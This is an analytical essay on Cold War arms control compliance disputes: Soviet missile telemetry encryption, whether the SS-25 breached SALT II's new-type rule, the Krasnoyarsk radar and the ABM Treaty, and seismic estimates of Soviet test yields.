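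Ordinary secrecy is a much better explanation for how the encryption began. Soviet negotiators cited missile accuracy, which SALT II did not limit, as an example of data they should be allowed to encrypt. In *Note to Mr. Duckett From David S. Brandwein*, Brandwein (1972) warned a CIA colleague that the U.S. Air Force also planned to encrypt the telemetry on all American missile tests by 1974. He worried that this might violate the ABM Treaty's ban on concealment, and wanted the Air Force to change its plans. The plan seems to have come from a security regulation on classified data. It is not evidence of Soviet motives, but it shows that a military could want to encrypt all its telemetry without having a treaty violation to hide.

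The timing fits Earle's explanation better than it fits secrecy alone. The increase came around 1981, while the Soviet Union first tested the SS-24, its declared new type, in 1982 and the SS-25 in 1983. These dates are too approximate to rule out a connection with new missiles. If the Soviets did stop encrypting after the earlier American complaint in the SCC, that also suggests they could adjust the practice for political reasons.

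Earle could be right even if Moscow was not using encryption as a threat. The Soviets may have wanted to encrypt their telemetry all along and held back while they hoped for a ratified treaty. Once Washington declined to ratify, they had less reason to make American verification easier. This explanation fits the evidence best, and it is consistent with Moscow's later acceptance of a treaty that banned most encryption and required the two sides to exchange recordings.

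An innocent motive would not have made the encryption compliant under the effect test. If Moscow did encrypt more than 90% of the SS-25's data, it probably withheld some that the United States needed, and so broke its political commitment. The more serious charge, that it was hiding an illegal missile, depended on whether the SS-25 was a new type.

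## The SS-25, a new missile or a modernised one

SALT II allowed the Soviet Union one new type of missile, and Moscow had already used that allowance on the SS-24. The SS-25, which was deployed on trucks, was therefore legal only if it was, as Moscow claimed, a modernised version of the SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s. When Reagan announced in 1986 that the United States would exceed the SALT II limits, he cited two Soviet programmes as violations of the treaty, the SS-25 and encryption, according to the Washington Post.

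### One new type each

The Carter administration first proposed banning new types of missile altogether, to slow the race to build better ones. The Soviets refused, and the two sides settled on one new type each. The United States could go ahead with its ten-warhead MX, and the Soviet Union could build a new missile with either one warhead or several. Ralph Earle told the Post that the final rule was only "a gesture" towards the limits on quality that Washington had wanted.

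Under the treaty text published by the American Presidency Project, a missile was new if it differed from those flight-tested by 1 May 1979 in the number of stages, in the type of fuel (liquid or solid) used in any stage, or by more than 5% in length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. The 5% margin applied to decreases as well as increases, although a missile could become lighter by carrying fewer warheads or decoys without counting as new. A state could not get around the margin through a series of small changes, because the comparison was always with the missiles of 1979.

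The rule covered flight tests as well as deployment, so Moscow could not fully undo a breach by withdrawing the missile. In June 1985 Reagan declared that the SS-25 violation "cannot be corrected by the Soviet Union", as *SALT Shakers* reported, and reserved the right to build a second new American missile in return. The United States was already in the early stages of developing one, the single-warhead Midgetman. Officials told the Post that the work was legal because the missile was still far from its first flight test.

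### Why Moscow chose the SS-13

The treaty gave Moscow a good reason to declare the SS-24 its new type. An existing type could not carry more warheads than it had carried in tests by May 1979, while the permitted new type could carry up to ten. The SS-24 had ten warheads and used solid fuel. The only Soviet ICBM already tested with ten was the SS-18, which was liquid-fuelled and much heavier, so the SS-24 could not have passed as a modernised version of an existing missile.

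The SS-25 had one warhead and used solid fuel, as the SS-13 did. The SS-16 was another possible ancestor, but SALT II barred the Soviet Union from producing, testing or deploying it. That made the SS-13 a convenient ancestor to claim, but the claim could still be true. A government that wanted two missiles under a rule allowing one new type could have told its engineers to keep the second within 5% of an old one.

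In October 1985 Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, confirmed that the Soviets were deploying the SS-25. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges* quoted him calling it "an unquestionable violation of Soviet assurances". The word "assurances" was accurate, because by 1983 only a political promise bound Moscow to SALT II. The newspaper's *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact* quoted the reply of Vladimir Lomeiko of the Soviet Foreign Ministry, who said that no deployment had taken place "that could be considered a breach of SALT II". He did not deny that the missile was being deployed. By June 1986 Weinberger was counting 72 missiles, "each one a violation".

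Washington said that the SS-25 differed from the SS-13 in size, range and propellant, according to the first of the two Los Angeles Times reports. Of these differences, only size counted under SALT II's test for a new type. The test did not include range, and a change of propellant counted only if a stage switched between liquid and solid fuel. Both missiles used solid fuel. The SS-25's mobility did not matter under SALT II either, because the protocol that would have banned mobile ICBMs applied only until the end of 1981. The test also covered throw-weight, which became the main subject of the public argument.

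### The two estimates

In 1985 Steven Miller wrote in *SALT Shakers* that nobody had said publicly how far the SS-25 exceeded the 5% margin. By June 1986 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had said that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50% greater than the SS-13's. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that month that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13 and overestimated the SS-25. The Washington Post reported that he cited "technicalities" that the United States rejected, but it did not explain what they were.

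Miller considered this a dispute about facts: "The treaty is clear; the evidence is not." He cited a report by the Arms Control Association, a private group that supported SALT, saying that American intelligence was less solid on the SS-13 than on newer and more important missiles. The Soviet Union had deployed only a limited number of SS-13s. The weaker intelligence made half of Akhromeyev's argument plausible, because an error in the old missile's weight would distort the comparison as much as an error in the new one's.

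### Could measurement error explain a 50% difference?

In 1980, before the SS-25 flew, Senator Humphrey asked how the United States could verify changes of 5% "measured from a baseline which we only know to within ten percent". He was writing about volume, which the rule did not directly limit. A missile could grow by 5% in both length and diameter, and so by almost 16% in volume (1.05³ = 1.158), without counting as a new type. But his question applies equally to throw-weight.

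Suppose that analysts knew each missile's throw-weight with a standard error of 10%, so that about two-thirds of such estimates would fall within 10% of the truth. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the ratio between the missiles would be about 14%:

√(0.10² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.14

If the two missiles had equal throw-weights, the 5% limit would be only about a third of a standard error from the true difference of zero (0.05 ÷ 0.14). Assuming normally distributed errors, the SS-25 would seem more than 5% heavier about 36% of the time and more than 5% lighter equally often, so analysts would wrongly identify a new type in about 72% of such comparisons. To reduce the chance of a false excess to 5%, they would have to know each throw-weight with a standard error of about 2%.

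A measured difference of 50% is much harder to attribute to measurement error. It is 45 percentage points above the limit, or about three standard errors (0.45 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 3.2). This slightly overstates the American case, because underestimating the SS-13 raises the ratio by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If the errors are treated as proportional, the gap is about 2.5 standard errors, and a missile exactly at the limit would appear at least 50% heavier about once in 170 comparisons.

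The result depends on how well Washington knew the SS-13. If the standard error was 20% for the SS-13 and still 10% for the SS-25, that result would appear about once in 18 comparisons even if the two were the same missile. That would still favour the American finding, but it would hardly make the violation "unquestionable".

More tests could reduce the random error. If each test gave an independent estimate with an error of 10%, the average of 25 tests would have an error of 2%. But if analysts left out the same component every time, or always counted one that the treaty excluded, more tests would not remove that error. Akhromeyev's reference to technicalities suggests he was alleging an error of this kind.

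Suppose, for illustration, that the American estimates were 1,000 kg for the SS-13 and 1,500 kg for the SS-25. These are the smallest errors that would bring the SS-25 back to the 5% limit:

| Which American estimate was wrong | True SS-13 throw-weight | True SS-25 throw-weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SS-13 only | 1,429 kg (43% higher) | 1,500 kg |
| SS-25 only | 1,000 kg | 1,050 kg (30% lower) |
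| Both, by the same percentage | 1,176 kg (18% higher) | 1,235 kg (18% lower) |

Akhromeyev claimed that both estimates were wrong, so his argument required a smaller error in each than if only one were wrong. An 18% error is large, but a disagreement over what to weigh could produce one.

### What counted as throw-weight

SALT II's definition of throw-weight did not mention the instruments a missile carries only during tests, or the shroud that protects its nose as it climbs through the atmosphere. Single-warhead missiles posed another problem, because the aiming device counted only if its power was below a certain limit. Two governments could therefore agree about every part of a missile and still calculate different throw-weights.

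These details mattered in later negotiations. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the two countries signed in July 1991, had a separate protocol on throw-weight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol* explains that START counted whatever separated from the final stage late in the flight, including telemetry packages. START excluded the shroud because the Soviets insisted it was not useful military payload.

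START also allowed for the extra telemetry equipment that the Soviets carried on early tests of a new missile. The first seven flights did not count towards the missile's throw-weight unless one of them exceeded the later flights by more than 20% or 250 kg, whichever was less. The negotiators evidently thought that test loads could differ from normal ones by this much. An 18% error in an American estimate was therefore conceivable if the analysts had counted the wrong equipment.

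But if the Americans had wrongly left 200 kg of instruments out of both estimates in the illustration, the corrected figures would be 1,200 kg and 1,700 kg, and the SS-25 would still be 42% heavier. An equal addition to both missiles would have to be 9,000 kg to bring the difference down to 5%. Moscow therefore needed a definition that added weight to the SS-13 and removed it from the SS-25. This could have happened if the SS-13 had carried much more of some disputed item, or if the Americans had counted an aiming device on the SS-25 that the treaty excluded. Akhromeyev's reply was possible but unconvincing without a list of the parts and their weights.

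The Soviets could have provided such a list. Miller pointed out that the dispute over extra silos in the 1970s had ended after Moscow told Washington what they contained. This time Moscow refused to discuss compliance with an unratified treaty, and according to the Post it would not disclose the specifications of its weapons. It kept other weapons' specifications secret too, so its silence on the SS-25 is only weak evidence of guilt.

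### The charge that assumed Moscow was right

Washington had a second charge in case the SS-25 did count as a modernised SS-13. For existing types with a single warhead and an aiming device, SALT II required the warhead to make up at least half of the throw-weight. Otherwise a state could test a powerful missile with one small warhead and later add more. In its January 1984 report, the White House alleged that the SS-25 broke this rule too, based on the one flight for which it had data.

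The 50% rule did not apply to a new type of missile, so the second charge depended on accepting Moscow's classification of the SS-25 as a modernised one. The two charges were alternatives and should not count as separate breaches.

Akhromeyev's claim about the SS-25 could have answered both. For example, if the missile had a 450 kg warhead and a throw-weight of 1,000 kg, the warhead would be 45% of the throw-weight, too little to pass the second test. If 150 kg of the throw-weight should not have counted, the share would rise to 53% and the missile would pass. His claim about the SS-13 could not affect this test, which involved only the SS-25.

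This charge did not depend on data about the old missile, which was poorly known. If analysts had overestimated all the SS-25's weights by the same percentage, the error would also have cancelled out. But a single test was weak evidence for the charge, particularly if the missile was carrying unusual equipment.

### The Soviet figures and files

START required both governments to declare the throw-weights of their missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* describes the exchange, which used data current as of 1 September 1990. The figures usually quoted from the exchange are 600 kg for the SS-13 and 1,000 kg for the SS-25. If those are correct, the Soviet Union declared a throw-weight for the SS-25 about 67% greater than the SS-13's, a larger difference than Washington had alleged.

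Rounding cannot account for this. The US State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight* required each side to give its figures to the nearest 50 kg. Even if the true values were 625 kg and 975 kg, the difference would still be 56%.

The definitions are a more serious complication, because a START figure could include equipment that SALT II left out. For the SS-25 to come within 5% of a 600 kg SS-13, its throw-weight under SALT II could not have exceeded 630 kg. At least 370 kg of its declared 1,000 kg would have had to be equipment that SALT II did not count, which is a lot for a missile with one warhead, while the SS-13's figure stayed the same.

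START credited each existing missile type with its greatest throw-weight in any flight test, which should also have helped the Soviet argument about the old missile. If the SS-13 had ever flown with a much heavier payload than the Americans realised, its declared figure should have reflected that. Moscow also had no obvious reason to exaggerate the SS-25's figure, because START limited the total throw-weight of each side's missiles. The declared figures therefore support the American case, although they do not prove what the throw-weights were under SALT II's definition.

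A later table from the Acronym Institute lists the SS-13 and SS-25 separately, but this is little proof that the SS-25 was a new missile. START had its own rules for distinguishing types, including a wider margin for throw-weight, and counting the missiles under it required separate entries.

Soviet archives could provide better evidence. Vitalii Kataev (also spelled Katayev) was a missile engineer who became a Central Committee official and took part in arms negotiations. *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (Porfirenko, 2007) catalogues his files at the Hoover Institution in California. One file contains proposals for "dismissing accusations" that Moscow had broken its obligations on missile defence and SALT II, with a Central Committee resolution of 20 April 1987. Another holds a March 1991 document on the START throw-weight protocol, and his listed computer files include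 material on the throw-weight of delivery vehicles.

The catalogue shows that Soviet leaders were still preparing answers to the American charges four years after the SS-25's first test. But officials would have needed answers whether or not the charges were true, and these entries do not mention the SS-25. A design document giving the weight of each part of the two missiles would be much stronger evidence than arguments written for use against Washington.

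The available evidence makes a breach of the 5% rule likely. An innocent mistake is less plausible here than in many compliance disputes, because the Soviet Union knew what its own missiles weighed. Its leaders may have believed that their definition of throw-weight kept the SS-25 within the limit. They had a reason to adopt such a definition, since the treaty allowed only one new missile and they wanted two. If they had no such definition, they knowingly broke a political promise while calling the missile a modernisation.

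## The Krasnoyarsk radar

The radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, was visible to any reconnaissance satellite, unlike the weights at issue in the SS-25 dispute, which only Moscow knew. The two governments argued about what the radar was for. Moscow said it would track satellites, which would have been legal under the ABM Treaty. The United States said it would watch for missiles, which the treaty did not allow at that site.

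An American satellite first detected the radar in July 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Analysts concluded that it had been under construction for several years and that Moscow must have planned it at the height of détente.

### Why warning radars had to face outward

A missile defence needs large radars to find incoming warheads and direct interceptors at them. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a 1988 memo from Nitze and Timbie to Secretary of State George Shultz, says both sides recognised in 1972 that these radars took longer to build than any other part of the defence. A country that already had the radars could add interceptors fairly quickly. The treaty's limits on radars therefore gave each side years of notice if the other began to build a forbidden defence.

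Both countries also wanted radars to warn them of an attack. Article VI(b) let them build more of these, but only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". The official American commentary on the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* explains that this kept warning radars from helping to defend the interior. A radar on the border can track approaching warheads only until they pass overhead, while one deep inside the country, looking across it, can track them much closer to their targets.

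Another provision, Agreed Statement F, covered large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can track many objects at once. It applied to any whose average power in watts, multiplied by the antenna's area in square metres, exceeded three million. The parties could build these radars only for permitted missile defences, test ranges, early warning, tracking objects in space or verifying agreements.

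A space-tracking radar was allowed to stand anywhere and face in any direction. Satellites pass over a country's interior as well as its borders, so restricting these radars to the border would have made little sense. But the exemption depended on the radar's purpose, and a radar that can track a satellite can often track a warhead too. A photograph could show whether a warning radar was in the right place, but a state could avoid the rule by claiming that the radar had another purpose.

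### The site and the design

The nearest border, with Mongolia, was more than 465 miles away. The antenna faced northeast across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*. A warning radar there would break both parts of Article VI(b), so the installation could be legal only under the exemption for space tracking.

The radar's design did not fit that exemption. The transmitter and receiver were in separate buildings, angled to watch for objects coming over the horizon, and the radar closely resembled eight others in the Soviet warning network. *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach* (Kaplan, 1985) cites a senior State Department official who said it was neither the kind of radar the Soviets used for space tracking nor in the right location.

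The Krasnoyarsk radar was suited to covering a gap in the Soviet warning network. American intelligence officials told Kaplan that the Soviets lacked coverage of attacks from the northern Pacific, where the US Navy could send its new Trident submarines. Soviet planners had drawn up an integrated network of warning radars and satellites in 1972, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), and a radar facing northeast would help complete it. The radar could probably have tracked satellites too, but satellite tracking did not explain why Moscow had copied a warning radar and pointed it at the gap.

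### Early warning or missile defence

Some Americans suspected that Krasnoyarsk had a more dangerous purpose, as a "battle management" radar that would follow individual warheads and direct interceptors at them. If so, the Soviet Union might be preparing the nationwide defence that the treaty was meant to prevent. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, said that radars of this kind were the foundation of any territorial defence. In *Soviet SALT Cheating*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Hamm argued that the United States should abrogate the treaty unless Moscow could refute the evidence of a missile-defence role, which put the burden of proof on Moscow.

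According to Kaplan, a classified 1984 CIA report concluded that Krasnoyarsk was not a missile-defence radar. It pointed in the wrong direction to track ICBMs coming from the United States, and it had one face, whereas Soviet missile-defence radars had four. Its frequency also made it vulnerable to the effects of nuclear explosions.

The radar's reported frequency was about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of the frequency modern battle-management radars use. The width of a radar's beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At 150 megahertz the wavelength is 2 metres, so an antenna 100 metres wide would produce a beam about 20 km across at a distance of 1,000 km. At 1,500 megahertz, the same antenna would produce a beam about 2 km across at that distance. A radar can locate an object more precisely than the width of its beam, but the lower frequency still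 makes it much less accurate.

Nuclear explosions also ionise the air, which then absorbs radio waves. At high altitude, the loss in decibels is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the frequency. Air that weakened a 1,500-megahertz radar signal by one decibel, or about a fifth, would weaken a 150-megahertz signal by about a hundred decibels, leaving the radar practically unable to detect anything. Low frequencies are good for detecting missiles at long range but poorly suited to directing a nuclear battle, because the radar has to keep working after the first explosions.

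Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, made some of these points in a written answer to Senator William Proxmire. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reported that Gates considered such radars vulnerable to direct attack and possibly to nuclear blackout. He doubted the value of a defence that relied on a few such installations. But he also wrote that analysts disagreed about whether the radar was suitable for battle management, and that the CIA was still concerned about a widespread Soviet missile defence.

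His colleague Lawrence Gershwin had told senators in June 1985 that the radar could pass its tracking data to other radars, which would then direct the interceptors. This was a more plausible military role, but Gershwin cautioned that this capability did not necessarily mean the Soviets intended to build a nationwide defence. Legal warning radars could do this too, so the capability was weak evidence of why the Soviets had built this one.

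The early-warning explanation faced one good objection. According to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a report on Krasnoyarsk ruled out early warning because a legal site on the northeastern border would have given Moscow six more minutes' notice. Six minutes matter a great deal when the missiles come from submarines. But the objection holds only if Soviet planners would have accepted any difficulty to gain that time. The officials who spoke to Kaplan thought the planners had chosen an inland site because a radar near the coast would have stood on frozen tundra, where it would be very hard to maintain and supply.

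The early-warning explanation gained support within the American government. The CIA's *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* (1986) was subtitled "Closing the Final Gap in Coverage". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Give 3 U.S. Lawmakers a Tour of Controversial Radar Site* reported that the Pentagon's *Soviet Military Power* described the radar in 1987 as a possible final link in a warning system.

### The visit of 1987

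In September 1987 Moscow let three Democratic congressmen, four congressional staff members and two scientists tour the site for about four hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reported that they took about 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete. They found shoddy buildings at least two years from completion, with no walls reinforced against a nuclear blast. Most floors had ordinary windows, and the site depended on outside power.

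The Los Angeles Times' *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk* called the radar a "fragile, hollow shell" that lacked even antennas. It also raised the possibility that the Soviets might have been removing equipment, because cables seemed to have been crudely cut. The missing electronics were therefore weak evidence of the radar's purpose. The thin walls were better evidence, since a radar meant to direct a nuclear battle would have needed strong walls, and these would have been hard to strengthen later.

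The visitors also claimed that the radar did not yet violate the treaty, because it was not operating and so had not been "deployed". *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk* answered that the American definition of "deploy" was to site or locate something at a particular place. It added that the treaty counted facilities under construction. This point was weaker, because that provision concerned the components of missile-defence systems, which do not include warning radars. But if a radar counted only once it was switched on, a state could legally build all but the last few parts, and the other side would lose the years of notice that the rule was supposed to provide.

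The State Department said that the visitors' findings did not change its conclusion. It was right that the radar breached the treaty, but the visit had made the battle-management theory less likely.

### What Soviet officials knew

In an internal reference note dated 24 December 1986, Katayev (1986), the Central Committee official whose papers are now at the Hoover Institution, conceded the American charge. He wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced into the country to cover the northeastern direction of missile attack. He also recorded that Moscow had repeatedly told the Americans it was for space tracking. Nine months later, the congressmen who toured the site were still told that it was for tracking satellites. The note is strong evidence of a violation, since Katayev had no apparent reason to invent one in an internal document. It also supports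 the early-warning explanation.

*The Big Five* (1995), by the former Soviet arms control experts Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, explains the choice of site. A legal site, such as one near Norilsk in the Arctic, had severe weather and no infrastructure to support construction. After much internal debate, Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff tipped the decision towards Krasnoyarsk, mainly because of cost. Michael Krepon discusses this account in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019).

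Savel'yev and Detinov wrote long after the event, but American intelligence officials had suggested much the same explanation in 1985. Savel'yev and Detinov's claim that nobody could have imagined the political trouble is harder to accept, because Article VI(b) plainly ruled out a warning radar at Krasnoyarsk and Soviet officials had debated the choice at length. Those officials seem to have knowingly broken the treaty to save money, and then lied about it.

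In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig used Katayev's papers to describe a missile defence research programme that the Soviet leadership approved in July 1985. The programme was meant to have the technology for a multi-layered defence ready by 1995 in case the country needed one, but the leadership did not commit to deploying it. One system in the programme, which the government had first approved in 1978, was supposed to protect "main administrative centers and military objects". The Americans were therefore right to suspect that Soviet engineers had ambitions beyond defending Moscow. But the leadership had not decided to build a nationwide defence, and according to Katayev's note, the radar had a different purpose.

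### From conversion to demolition

In March 1984 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) thought the radar was an isolated problem and that the two sides could negotiate a solution. Reaching one took more than five years, partly because Moscow kept asking for something in return. In October 1985 it offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped work on a new radar at Thule in Greenland and gave up its plans for another at Fylingdales in England. A Soviet proposal that appeared in the Danish press in 1987 would have limited the Krasnoyarsk radar's power supply and allowed regular inspections to show that it could only track satellites.

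In October 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a halt to the radar's construction. The next month, Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues (1987), in *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, proposed further terms to the Soviet leadership, including, as a last resort, removing the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. This promise would have helped Moscow restrain the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile-defence programme. The paper called "all other" American accusations biased and untrue, which suggests that its signatories knew the one about the radar was different.

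Gorbachev made a more public offer in September 1988, to turn the station into an international centre for space research. This would have made the cover story true but left the radar's buildings standing. Nitze and Timbie explained that Moscow had to eliminate the site's early-warning capability and restore the construction time that the treaty was meant to guarantee. If the buildings stayed, the Soviets could later refit them much faster than they could build a new radar. Nitze and Timbie wanted Moscow to destroy both antennas and the buildings that held them, though the power supply and some support buildings could stay. American instructions in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, also required negotiators to reject any proposal that merely removed equipment.

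The dispute outlasted the Reagan administration. Two days before leaving office, Reagan wrote in his diary that there was no time to change the finding to a "Material Breach" (quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*). In treaty law, a material breach is a violation serious enough to let the other party suspend or end the treaty. The Bush administration inherited a policy of signing no new strategic arms agreement until Moscow resolved the violation.

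Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, finally gave way in September 1989. According to Arms Control Wonk, he told Secretary of State James Baker that Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar, built there for convenience and to save money, and that Moscow would dismantle it. This time he asked for nothing in return. In October he told the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty".

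According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, Shevardnadze said the leadership had taken four years to sort the matter out. He implied that the military had misled the civilians, which may be true of the early years. But Katayev had recorded the violation almost three years before the speech, and Shevardnadze himself had signed the paper of November 1987. By then the leadership was mainly seeking favorable terms in return for correcting the violation.

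After the ABM Treaty ended in 2002, Russia was free to build warning radars inland. CSIS's *Russia Adds 3 New Radars to Missile Early Warning System* lists one in the Krasnoyarsk region, which suggests the area was useful for early warning.

### Thule and Fylingdales

Moscow complained about Thule and Fylingdales soon after the Americans raised Krasnoyarsk, and used the complaint as a bargaining chip, but it was still a serious one. Both sites already had early-warning radars in 1972, which the treaty let the United States keep. Those radars used dish and other fixed reflector antennas. The US Air Force ordered a phased-array radar for Thule in 1983, and it began operating in 1987. Construction of another began at Fylingdales in 1989.

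Article VI(b) covered all warning radars deployed "in the future". Greenland and England are not on the periphery of American territory, and the Fylingdales radar would have three faces covering every direction. If the radars at these sites were new deployments, they violated the article.

Washington said it was only modernising existing radars. This was reasonable up to a point, because a right to keep a radar would be worth little if its owner could never replace worn-out parts. But the treaty's article on modernisation and replacement covered missile-defence systems and their components, and did not mention warning radars. Agreed Statement F also placed special limits on large phased arrays, which the old radars were not. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Radar Race Could Stall Arms Control* compared the American argument to the joke about grandfather's axe, which is still his although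 it has had a new head and two new handles. The article said that the owner had in this case turned the axe into an illegal chain saw.

The United States had once shared some of these doubts. In 1980 the Air Force told Congress it had decided against phased arrays at the two sites, partly because they might conflict with the ABM Treaty. The treaty's American negotiators later disagreed about the radars. Gerard Smith, the head of the delegation, thought both were probably violations, while his colleague Sidney Graybeal defended them. John Rhinelander, the delegation's legal adviser, rated Thule at about 60 and Fylingdales at about 70 on a scale from 0 (full compliance) to 100 (the clearest possible violation).

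Based on the treaty's text alone, Moscow had the better argument, but the treaty had no rule on modernising warning radars, so the case was less clear than Krasnoyarsk. Moscow also suggested, in the paper of November 1987, that the two radars resembled missile-defence radars. This argument was much weaker, because both were too far from the United States to contribute much to its defence. The Soviets were leaping from a radar's location and type to a hidden missile defence, as some Americans had done with Krasnoyarsk.

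The dispute also caused trouble among America's allies. *The Modernization of the US Radar Installation at Thule, Greenland* (Fischer 1993) describes it as a major issue in Danish security policy, particularly in early 1987. In February 1990 the United States agreed to let Soviet experts visit both sites, but continued to deny that either radar broke the treaty.

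## Soviet test yields and the 150-kiloton limit

While the Reagan administration was pressing Moscow about Krasnoyarsk, it also accused the Soviet Union of likely violations of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The treaty limited the yield of tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The dispute was about how large the Soviet tests had been, and much of it concerned the properties of the rock under Nevada.

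### The limit and its margin

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalled that the two delegations had to draft the text with a blank for the limit. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived. Kissinger learned overnight that Secretary of Defense Schlesinger insisted on at least 150, and raised the American offer before the Soviets had answered. The limit took effect at the end of March 1976, although neither country ratified the treaty until 1990.

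The two sides allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly. According to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The understanding did not define how large a slight breach could be, so even a perfectly accurate measurement of 160 kilotons would not have proved a violation.

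The treaty also required each side to give the other geological data and the yields of two past or future tests from each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. Some senators opposed ratification because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough. Their opposition also kept the United States from getting data that could have improved the measurements. But the data might not have satisfied them, because the original treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported.

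### From a seismogram to a yield

Seismometers around the world easily detect a 150-kiloton explosion, and at that size analysts can tell it from an earthquake. To estimate the yield, they measured P waves, the compressional waves that travel through the Earth and arrive first. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, gives the formula for the magnitude:

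m = log₁₀(A/T) + B

A is the largest amplitude of the wave in nanometres, T is the duration of one cycle in seconds, and B corrects for distance. Analysts averaged the results from many stations and then converted the magnitude into a yield, Y, in kilotons:

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

American analysts worked out the constant, a, and the slope, b, from explosions whose yields they knew, mostly in Nevada and at a French site in the Sahara. The slope is how quickly magnitude grows with yield, and the constant depends on the site.

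Nevada is geologically young, and the rock deep beneath it is unusually hot, possibly partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy in a P wave. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is on older, colder and more solid rock, which transmits P waves well. The same explosion therefore produces a higher magnitude there, so the value of a in the formula must be higher. Seismologists call the difference the "bias" between the sites.

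Suppose b is 0.75 and the bias is 0.4. A 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk then has a magnitude of a + 0.4 + 0.75 log₁₀ 150, where a is the constant for Nevada. An analyst who applies the Nevada formula without correcting for the bias will overestimate the logarithm of the yield by 0.4 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.533. This multiplies the estimated yield by 10^0.533, or about 3.4, so a legal test appears to have a yield of about 510 kilotons.

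The estimate depends heavily on how much of the bias the analyst subtracts:

| Correction applied, if the true bias is 0.4 | Estimated yield of a 150-kiloton test |
| --- | --- |
| None | 512 kt |
| 0.2 | 277 kt |
| 0.35 | 175 kt |
| 0.4 | 150 kt |
| 0.45 | 129 kt |

The United States had seen this effect at one of its own sites. In 1965 it exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot in Alaska, where the rock also transmits P waves well. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

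### The correction that Washington chose

When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration complained privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel unanimously agreed that the estimates needed correcting, but recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the official correction at 0.2 and wrote that the evidence at the time already supported at least 0.40.

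According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel wanted to be fairly sure that it did not underestimate the yield of a Soviet test. A low correction reduces the chance of missing a violation, but it also makes legal tests near the limit look like violations. Using one was a reasonable way to decide which tests deserved a closer look, but a poor basis for accusing another government of breaking a treaty.

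The timing of the Soviet tests also raised suspicion. The largest magnitudes at Semipalatinsk rose from about 5.8 to 6.2 roughly two years after the limit took effect. Some Americans assumed that the Soviets had been testing right up to 150 kilotons in those two years, which would have put the later tests far above it. But Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, later derived a formula for Shagan River, the part of the site used for the largest tests:

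m = 4.48 + 0.79 log₁₀ Y

With this formula, a magnitude of 5.8 corresponds to about 47 kilotons and 6.2 to about 150. The Soviets had apparently stayed well below the limit and then moved up to it. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions one possible reason, which is that they moved their larger tests from Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, to Semipalatinsk.

The Reagan administration repeatedly told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Some of its supporters left out the word "likely", and the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) referred to Soviet violations.

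Officials also emphasised that seismic estimates were uncertain by a factor of two. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have been as large as 300 or as small as 75. Because the 95% applied to the whole range between those figures, the chance that the true yield was above 300 kilotons was only about 1 in 40.

A government planning to cheat could not have relied on this uncertainty. If the errors were random, a 200-kiloton test would have had about a one-in-five chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, and the chance of five such tests all being measured that low was about 1 in 2,500. But an error in the bias correction would shift every estimate in the same direction, so the size of the correction mattered more than the random scatter.

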